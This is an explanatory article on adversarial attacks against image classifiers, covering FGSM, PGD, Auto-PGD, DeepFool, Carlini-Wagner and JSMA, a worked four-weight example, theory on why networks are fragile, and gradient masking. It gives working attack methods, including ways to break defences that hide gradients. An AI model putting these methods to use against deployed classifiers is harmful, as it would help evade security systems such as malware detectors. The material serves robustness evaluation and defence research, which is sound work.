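# Gradient, minimum-norm and feature-based adversarial attacks: how they work and what each exploits in a model

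## Three ways to attack one classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the usual demonstration is a pair of pictures that look identical to a person but get different labels from a neural network. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows such a pair. The network classifies the first picture as a robin with 98.23% confidence. No pixel in the second picture differs from the first by more than 4/255 of the brightness scale, but the network assigns the second picture to another class.

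Several methods can compute such a change, but they don't all have the same goal. Comparing them requires a few terms.

A classifier takes a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness values of its pixels) and returns one class from a fixed set. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities, and returns the most probable class. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the output is, given the correct label. It is near zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near one and grows as that probability falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input, guided by the input gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss, or a logit, changes as each input value changes. The attack succeeds once the input crosses a decision boundary, the set of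 inputs at which the predicted class switches from one to another.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and gradients. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that this is a lot to assume about a real attacker, but they justify the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Adversarial training, which is among the most promising defences according to the NIST taxonomy, means training a model on perturbed inputs with their correct labels.

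### Three questions an attacker can ask

In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker sets a maximum perturbation size, the budget ε, and makes the classifier's answer as wrong as possible within that limit. On any one input, the attack either flips the answer or fails to.

A minimum-norm attack tries to find the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. It returns a distance, which is the size of the change it found.

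An influential-feature attack ranks the input values by how much each one affects the classifier's answer, then changes only the few at the top.

The question about influential inputs is the oldest. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts how researchers in 2004 and 2005 fooled linear spam filters by altering a few words per message, starting with the words that carried the largest weights, so that the spam stayed readable. In 2013, two groups independently applied the other two questions to neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They coined the term "adversarial examples". *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013,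 grew out of work on malware detection. It limited how far an attacker could alter a file and lowered the detector's score as much as possible within that limit, because a file that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by shifting the detection threshold a little.

### Measuring a change

Whether a change is "small" depends on how it is measured. The field uses four measures and calls them all norms. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, though mathematically it is not a true norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

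The choice of norm affects how the altered image looks. Biggio and Roli describe attacks under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit as a faint blur over the whole image, since every pixel changes slightly. An ℓ1 limit produces something like salt-and-pepper noise, because a few pixels change a lot and most do not change at all.

### A worked example

Take a classifier with four input values and two classes, A and B. It computes

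score = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + constant

and answers A when the score is positive, B when it is negative. The score is the logit of A minus the logit of B. For one particular input the score is 2, the answer A is correct, and the attacker wants B, so the score has to come down to 0 (and then a hair further, which the arithmetic below ignores).

This linear classifier is far simpler than a neural network but has the same weakness. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already reported adversarial examples in shallow linear models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) criticizes readers for treating the problem as a flaw specific to deep networks, even though linear classifiers share it.

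The input gradient of the score is the list of weights, (4, −2, 1, 1), for every input. At a score of 2, the model gives class A a probability of 0.88, and the gradient of the usual loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is the weight list multiplied by −0.12. The direction that raises the loss fastest is therefore the one that lowers the score fastest.

If the attacker changes the four values by δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and δ₄, the score changes by 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄. The attacker needs that sum to reach −2, and the smallest change that achieves this depends on how the size of a change is measured.

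Suppose first that the attack has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, so each value can move by up to ε independently of the others. The attacker lowers the score most by moving all four values by the full ε, each against the sign of its weight. The first, third and fourth go down, and the second goes up. This lowers the score by 4ε + 2ε + ε + ε = 8ε. With ε = 0.2, the score falls by 1.6 to 0.4, so no perturbation within that budget can flip the answer. With ε = 0.3, it falls to −0.4 and the answer flips. The score reaches zero at ε = 2/8 = 0.25.

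If we instead measure a perturbation by its straight-line length, moving all four values equally is inefficient, because a step in the third value is as long as the same step in the first but lowers the score by only a quarter as much. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length r can change the score by at most r times the length of the weight list, and it reaches that maximum only when it points directly along or against the weights. The weight list has length √(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √22, about 4.69. The shortest perturbation that works therefore has length 2/√22, about 0.43, and equals the weight list multiplied by −2/22, or roughly (−0.36, +0.18, −0.09, −0.09). *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) gives the general formula, which is the score times the weights divided by the squared length of the weights, up to sign.

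The last attack changes only one value. The first value has the largest weight, so it needs the smallest move, 2/4 = 0.5. The second value alone would have to move by 1, and the third or the fourth by 2. Spreading the change over several values can't bring the total below 0.5, because one unit of change moves the score by at most four units.

| Perturbation | Values changed (ℓ0) | Total change (ℓ1) | Length (ℓ2) | Largest change (ℓ∞) |
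|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (−0.36, +0.18, −0.09, −0.09) | 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| (−0.50, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three perturbations bring the same input to the same boundary. Asking which one is smallest has no answer until somebody names the norm.

### What each threshold measures

Each threshold is the score divided by a different measure of the weights. For the ℓ∞ threshold, the measure is the sum of their absolute values, 8. For the ℓ2 threshold, it is their straight-line length, √22, and the result is the geometric distance from the input to the decision boundary. For the single-value threshold, it is the largest absolute value, 4. Mathematicians call these pairings dual norms: a limit on the largest change is paired with the sum of the absolute weights, a limit on the total change with the largest absolute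 weight, and a limit on the straight-line length of the change with the straight-line length of the weights.

The pairing matters to defenders too. Biggio and Roli cite a result by Xu and colleagues that training a linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, against worst-case noise of bounded size amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The penalty uses the dual of the norm that bounds the noise, so choosing the noise norm also determines which norm of the weights is penalized.

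These properties can differ greatly. For example, one classifier might have 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and another might have a single weight of 100 and zeros everywhere else. If both give a score of 2, moving every input by 0.02 can flip either one. Changing only one input can flip the second classifier with a move of 0.02, but the first would need a move of 200, which is impossible for a pixel whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Many weak sensitivities can therefore add up to a serious weakness that a single-input attack would not reveal.

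The ℓ0 norm counts how many values change, not how far each one moves, so without a further limit, changing one value is always enough. Real inputs do have limits. If no value in the example may move by more than 0.3, the attacker starts with the value that has the largest weight and works down. The first value contributes 1.2, the second 0.6, and the third the remaining 0.2, so the attack changes three values.

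Biggio and colleagues observed this in a real detector, whose classifiers judged PDF files by how often certain keywords occurred. The attacker could add keywords, up to a maximum total, but not remove them. Against a linear support vector machine, the attack added the keyword with the highest weight, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached the maximum, then moved on to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough. The attack picked out influential features without being programmed to, because following a linear model's gradient under an ℓ1 limit has that effect.

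The thresholds also determine robust accuracy. Suppose the test set has three inputs, all classified correctly, with scores of 1, 2 and 4. Their ℓ∞ thresholds are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so robust accuracy is two thirds at a budget of 0.2 and one third at 0.3. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, recommend looking at the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, because an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another. One run of a minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve, since it finds a separate distance for each input, while a fixed-budget attack produces only one point per run.

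An attacker can choose the norm separately from the question, whether fixed-budget or minimum-norm. The example pairs the fixed-budget question with ℓ∞ and the minimum-norm question with ℓ2 only out of habit. An attacker can also fix an ℓ2 length of 0.5 and ask how far the score will fall (from 2 to about −0.35). *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) poses the fixed-budget question under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits.

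On a linear model, the choice between a fixed-budget attack and a minimum-norm attack hardly matters. Within a given norm, the most damaging direction also leads to the nearest boundary point, so both attacks return the same perturbation at different lengths. In a neural network the gradient varies from one input to the next, so the two attacks can return different directions. The steepest direction may change along the way to the boundary. The gradient may also be close to zero. Biggio and colleagues found neural networks much harder to evade than support vector machines, and attributed this to flat regions of the score where the descent stopped after a few steps. The networks were not necessarily safer, because the attack evaded them far more often when it also steered towards regions full of legitimate files.

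### Does the division hold?

Plenty of published taxonomies do not draw these lines. The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 is the most official of them, and it files fixed-budget and minimum-norm methods together under the heading "optimization-based methods". The heading covers both of the 2013 attacks and four later ones:

- the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the signs of the input gradient;
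- projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps and returns to the budget whenever one overshoots;
- DeepFool, which jumps repeatedly to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation;
- the Carlini–Wagner attack, which weighs the size of the perturbation against the class scores.

That section has no separate heading for saliency attacks, which rank pixels by influence. Guo and colleagues similarly treat "gradient-based (optimization-based)" as the name of a single type, and contrast it with attacks that use a generative model to produce the adversarial input.

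Lindqvist and Izmailov (2020), in *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, explicitly argue for grouping the leading attacks together because they all use gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack runs backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, through the classifier. DeepFool needs the derivative for its linear approximation. Even the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), the best-known influential-feature attack, ranks pixels using the classifier's gradient. Lindqvist and Izmailov wanted a defence, and a single one that spoiled gradients might stop all of these attacks.

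About the tools they are right. If the three families are supposed to differ in whether they use gradients, the division fails.

But papers that do split the attacks group them differently. Serban and colleagues separate "optimisation" attacks, which include PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, from attacks on "sensitive features", which include FGSM and JSMA. This puts FGSM and PGD in different groups, although PGD is essentially repeated FGSM, as *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) presents it. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitive-feature attacks also use optimisation. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) groups attacks by how many iterations they need, separating FGSM and JSMA, which need at most hundreds, from Carlini–Wagner, which needs thousands. *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural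 Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) instead puts FGSM with Carlini–Wagner, because both compute the derivative of an attack objective, while JSMA computes the derivative of the model's outputs.

Recent papers still classify these attacks differently. In January 2026, *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* called all five "gradient-based". In May 2026, *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* listed gradient-based and optimisation-based attacks as separate classes and put Carlini–Wagner in the second.

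It is better to sort attacks by objective and constraint. Cinà and colleagues give the attacker two conflicting goals, to make the wrong answer as confident as possible and to keep the perturbation as small as possible. A fixed-budget attack caps the perturbation's size and pushes for the wrong answer within that limit, while a minimum-norm attack requires the wrong answer and minimizes the perturbation. *VoteAlign* (November 2026) describes the standard attacks in the same way, with PGD working under a budget and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner seeking small changes that cross the decision boundary.

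Influential-feature attacks fit this scheme less well because they restrict which values may change, a constraint in the ℓ0 norm, rather than trading confidence against size in a third way. There are decent reasons to keep them as a separate family, although they could also be treated as a special case alongside the other two. They make a yes-or-no choice about each pixel, while the other attacks adjust all the values continuously, so the algorithms look different and fail in different ways. Also, as the four-weight example shows, an attack on one value depends on the largest sensitivity, which an attack on all values at once can leave almost unmeasured.

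Some attacks sit on the borders whatever the scheme.

The 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues is a minimum-norm attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the paper that introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, restates the problem as finding the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen label. That is hard to solve directly, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a constant c times the squared length of the perturbation, plus the loss for the chosen label. This formula sets no limit on the perturbation's size and does not strictly require a wrong answer. The attack is minimum-norm because it searches over c. In the worked example, with the score standing in for the loss, the best perturbation for a given c is the weight list multiplied by −1/(2c). With c = 11 the score moves only halfway to the boundary, and with c = 2 it goes far past it. With c = 5.5 it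 lands exactly on the boundary, and the perturbation has the same length as before, 0.43.

Fixed-budget attacks can also be used to estimate the minimum norm. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark that ranks attack implementations, searches for the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds. In the example, the search would fail at 0.2, succeed at 0.3, and then close in on 0.25. Each run is still a fixed-budget attack, so if misleading gradients make those runs fail, the resulting distance will be too large. The search's results can therefore be compared with those of minimum-norm attacks, but its failures should be explained as those of fixed-budget attacks.

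JSMA is the hardest attack to place in one family. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) describes it as changing the two most salient input values in each round, one to lower the probability of the correct class and the other to raise that of the target class, which keeps the number of changed values small. Its objective makes it a greedy minimum-norm attack in ℓ0, but it counts as an influential-feature attack because it chooses which values to change by ranking them by saliency. The ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack has the same goal, but it comes from a general scheme for minimising perturbation size in several norms, so it fits better in the minimum-norm family.

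*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) describes a more recent hybrid, which combines the template of a fixed-budget attack with the importance scores of an influential-feature attack. It starts from FGSM and replaces the gradient with SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its input values according to how much each contributed. The paper reports that the attack causes misclassifications more reliably than its gradient-based counterpart, especially on models with hidden gradients. Such an attack is a fixed-budget attack if it changes every pixel slightly, and an influential-feature attack if it changes only the few pixels with the highest scores.

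Hidden-feature attacks target the activations of an inner layer instead of the final output. They can be combined with a perturbation budget, a search for the smallest change, or a limit on the number of pixels changed.

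## Attacks that follow the gradient within a fixed budget

The attacker in the four-weight example flipped the answer by moving every input value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, against the sign of its weight. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does the same to a neural network, using the input gradient in place of the weights. Iterated FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Auto-PGD repeat this step many times. They differ in where they start, how far they move each time and what they do when progress stalls.

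### One step along the signs

Close to an input x, the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, where δᵢ is the change to value i and gᵢ is the matching entry of the input gradient. Treating this sum as exact means replacing the loss with a linear function, or linearising it. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ range from −ε to +ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, −ε. Each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and no perturbation within the budget can do better. The resulting attack, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, fits on one line:

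x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" turns each of its entries into +1, −1 or 0. The attack needs only one run of backpropagation. Because it ignores the sizes of the entries, a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This doesn't make the perturbation any larger under an ℓ∞ limit, which counts only the largest change to any pixel.

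Under an ℓ2 limit, taking the sign does require a larger perturbation, as in the four-weight example, where the sign pattern needed a length of 0.50 and the weight direction only 0.43. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, compared three attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while holding the total amount of perturbation equal. The iterated sign attack needed the most iterations. They attribute this to the sign discarding the relative sizes of the gradient entries. That is a fair criticism when total size is the measure, but not under ℓ∞.

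On a linear classifier, the direction is exact, but the predicted rise in the loss is not. In the four-weight example with ε = 0.3, the linearised loss rises from 0.13 to 0.41, while the true loss reaches 0.91 because the loss curves upwards as the score falls.

### Many steps, starting from a random point

A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step can overshoot. Suppose that raising one input value lowers the score from 0.4 at a rate of 1 until the value has moved by 0.5, after which the score climbs at a rate of 2. With a budget of 1, FGSM moves the value by 1 in a single step and the score rises to 0.9, so the model is more confident in the right answer than before. Two steps of 0.25 lower the score to −0.1, which changes the model's answer.

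Iterated FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method, takes such smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Ozbulak and colleagues write it in its targeted form:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇J(xₙ)))

J is the loss for the target class, so the attack subtracts the step to lower the loss. An untargeted attack uses the loss for the correct class and adds the step. The step size α is smaller than ε. "Clip" moves any value outside the budget or the valid brightness range back to the nearest allowed value.

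*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard version. PGD starts at a random point within the budget, then alternates between a gradient step and a projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, the projection is the same clipping as before, so PGD is essentially iterated FGSM with a random start. For ℓ2, the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction.

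They used PGD to train networks as well as to attack them. One network classified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The MNIST budget was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 budget was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Against the adversarially trained networks, every extra bit of search lowered robust accuracy:

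| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, longer run (100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starting points | 89.3% | not tested |

An evaluation that stopped at FGSM would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

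PGD could still be missing far worse inputs elsewhere in the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the budget, with angles between them close to 90 degrees, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist, but thought that gradients would rarely lead to them.

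Restarts are still worth running because an input near the decision boundary may need only slightly more loss to flip. On MNIST, increasing the number of starting points from one to twenty cut accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per input also raised PGD's success rate on vision transformers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

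### Auto-PGD

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a vulnerable model look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a high iteration count is little evidence that an attack is strong. The paper's replacement, Auto-PGD, requires the user to set only the number of iterations.

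Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each input value. At every iteration it computes an ordinary projected gradient step, takes three quarters of it, adds one quarter of the previous move and projects again. The contribution from the previous move, called momentum, damps the jumps that such a large early step would otherwise cause.

Auto-PGD can halve its step size at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then. After a halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. The large early steps therefore explore the whole region the budget allows, and the smaller later ones refine the best point.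 When more iterations are available, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 published models designed for ℓ∞ robustness. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average robust accuracy was only slightly lower under Auto-PGD (54.00%) than under the best single PGD version (54.84%). Auto-PGD's larger benefit is that users don't have to guess a step size for each new model.

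More recently, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks, allowing each the same number of forward and backward passes through each model and keeping the best perturbation it found, not the last. Auto-PGD and PDPGD were among the strongest, but Auto-PGD needed more computation, especially on high-dimensional data such as ImageNet. VFGA is fast because it stops early, but its success rate was much lower on more complex models. The choice of software library mattered even more. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the best results from all the attacks combined, and on CIFAR-10 Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

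### Many small sensitivities

All these attacks rely on the gradient at one point being informative about points a short distance away. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes the stronger claim that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and that in high dimensions a small change to the input can greatly change a linear function's output.

As with the classifier with 10,000 small weights, a sign perturbation of size ε changes a linear score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of their weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With a budget of 8/255 and weights of ±0.01, the sign perturbation moves the score by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size, with each value equally likely to go up or down, typically moves it by about 0.017, because most of the changes cancel. The sign perturbation therefore moves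 the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as random noise typically does.

The gap explains why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. In the paper's experiments on MNIST, FGSM at ε = 0.25 caused an error rate of 89.4% in a normally trained maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Adding random noise of the same size during training left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

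Neural networks are nonlinear, but their designers keep them close to linear because linear models are easier to train. A ReLU, the most common unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. If the slope changes little from one piece to the next, an attack that is exact for a linear model should also work against the network.

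With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM caused a 99.9% error rate in a classifier with no hidden layer, at an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of its inputs, at an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network had an error rate of 87.15%. People can still read the MNIST digits at ε = 0.25 because, as the paper points out, the original pixels are nearly all black or white.

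Two other results give more direct evidence about linearity. When the experimenters moved one image along its FGSM direction, the maxout network's logits followed nearly straight lines, and the network misclassified the image over a wide stretch of the path instead of in small pockets. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a deliberately nonlinear model that responds only near particular points. FGSM still gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images.

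The transfer of mistakes from one model to another also supports this hypothesis. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier for the same data, they should share their errors, and the networks tested largely did. When the maxout network and the classifier without hidden layers both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The RBF and maxout networks agreed in only 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. According to the paper, the hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

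However, success with one step is weaker evidence of a linear loss than it seems, because FGSM succeeds whenever its step ends in another class, even if the loss doesn't rise linearly along the way.

### What theorems add

Mathematicians have since proved that one gradient step is enough in some simple networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied two-layer networks with random weights and inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values. With high probability, three things hold:

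- The output is of constant size, however large d is.
- The gradient also has a roughly constant length.
- Within any distance much shorter than √d, the gradient hardly changes.

A step of constant length along or against the gradient therefore changes the output by a constant amount, enough to flip its sign. The step is about 1/√d times the length of the input, so it becomes relatively smaller as the dimension d grows. The proof covers ReLU networks that are somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide. Daniely and Shacham had earlier proved a similar result for many gradient steps and much narrower networks.

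Later papers relaxed the conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to other activation functions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves it for any fixed number of layers, again because the gradient barely changes near the input. The constants get worse with depth, and the result fails for very deep random networks because they compute nearly the same output everywhere, so there is no nearby boundary to cross.

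Results on random, untrained networks leave open whether training removes the vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) gives a partial answer by studying "lazy" training, in which a very wide network learns its task while its weights stay close to their random starting values. A single gradient step also fools these networks.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, drop the requirement that the weights stay near their starting values. For two-layer ReLU networks and nearly orthogonal training examples, they construct a robust network, with one unit per example, in which flipping any answer takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. Gradient descent with very small steps instead converges to networks in which a far smaller perturbation flips the answer on every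 training example. If the number of examples m grows in proportion to d and the examples are close enough to orthogonal, the length of that perturbation stays constant as d grows.

The perturbation is the sum of the training examples of one class minus the sum of those of the other, scaled. When the m training examples are orthogonal, it changes the input's similarity to each by only about one part in m, but together these changes flip the output. Small effects again add up, this time over training examples instead of pixels. Because the perturbation depends only on the training data, it works, with the appropriate sign, on every input and on every such network that training might produce. This matches the universal and transferable perturbations found in experiments.

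The theorem applies only when the number of examples is limited relative to the input dimension d, to roughly d if the examples are orthogonal. But in experiments, the same perturbation flipped almost all the labels on much larger datasets.

### Where linearity falls short

The most direct test of the linear explanation is in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which computes exactly where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line. If the network were linear around an input, the input and its FGSM example should lie in the same piece. They did not, and FGSM directions crossed more pieces than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

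The number of linear pieces along a line does falsify exact linearity, but the theorems require only that the gradient change little compared with its own length. A function can have hundreds of kinks along a line and still meet that condition if each one bends it only slightly. Counting pieces doesn't measure how much the gradient changes, so it doesn't rule out approximate linearity. Supporting that weaker claim requires evidence about the size of the bends.

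Results from PGD show that even approximate linearity has limits. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations matched the gradient's direction less well. Networks they trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, but had no robustness to PGD. Adversarial inputs remained nearby, but the gradient at the starting point no longer led straight to them. With smaller budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar inputs.

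Linearity also cannot explain why training produces a fragile function. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that resists small perturbations, and Vardi and colleagues construct one that training does not find. They attribute the fragility to gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions, while a rival account attributes it to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

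Near-linearity is best understood as the reason one-step attacks work so often. PGD only needs the gradient at each step to lead to a higher loss, however much the function curves between the start and end of the run.

### A loss with no slope

The gradient can mislead an attack even when adversarial inputs exist nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it doesn't make the model any safer. The arithmetic of the usual loss can be enough to cause it.

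That loss is called the cross-entropy. Write z_y for the logit of the correct class y, and p for the probabilities. Then

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … )

and its input gradient is

(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ·∇zᵢ over the wrong classes.

Every term contains a factor that goes to zero as the model becomes certain of the correct class. If the logits are 12, 0 and −3, with the correct class first, the top two differ by 12, so the second class has a probability of about e^−12, or 0.000006. The gradient is tiny, but FGSM and PGD still take a full step for every nonzero entry because they use only its sign.

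Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes them 120, 0 and −30. The largest logit stays the largest for every input, so no label or decision boundary changes. But the gap is now 120, and e^−120 is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, every term of the gradient is zero, and FGSM returns the original image. PGD also fails if the gradient is zero at its random starting point. A robustness test would therefore show a large improvement even though the decision boundaries are the same.

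Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of a published CIFAR-10 model's gradient was exactly zero, and that 100 iterations of PGD barely reduced the model's accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner had already encountered such vanishing gradients in their work on defensive distillation, an early defence.

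Ozbulak and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient is useful early in a targeted attack because it pushes the current class down and the target class up. The gradient fades to zero once the network confidently assigns the input to the target class, so the attack cannot strengthen the wrong answer any further. Taking the sign of the gradient doesn't help once its entries are too small for the computer to represent.

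One remedy is to work with the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner's loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which involves no exponentials, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

In the example, the loss equals −12/15 = −0.8, and multiplying the logits by 10 leaves it at −120/150 = −0.8. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it either. The loss is positive only when the model answers wrongly. While the answer is still correct, the denominator makes the loss higher when the second-highest logit is close to the highest and well above the third, which steers the search towards a change of answer. The formula needs at least three classes.

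The choice between these losses can strongly affect the result of a test. On the model with the vanishing gradients, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with a targeted version of DLR. On another CIFAR-10 defence, the corresponding accuracies were 89.48% and 0.00%. Carlini and Wagner's loss did as well as DLR on many models, but it was up to 21 points worse on some and never more than 5 points better on any.

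### Recognising gradient masking

Large logits are one cause of useless gradients, and a defence's design can be another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on making gradients useless. Its attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, under the conditions specified in each defence's paper.

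"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" sorts the causes of gradient masking into three kinds and develops a countermeasure for each. "Shattered" gradients come from operations with no usable derivative, such as some ways of cleaning up an image before classification. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If the cleaned image is close to the original, it is often good enough to treat the cleaning step as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. "Stochastic" gradients come from randomness in the defence, and the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, and the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the whole chain. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not depend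 on masking. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, while most of the seven that did depend on masking fell below 10%.

The same paper lists five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
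- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

Each sign is a result that should be impossible if the gradient attack is working properly. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit can always turn it into a picture of something else, so an unlimited attack should always succeed. The CIFAR-10 defence that kept 89.48% accuracy against cross-entropy shows the second sign. The Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients, cut its accuracy to 35.82%.

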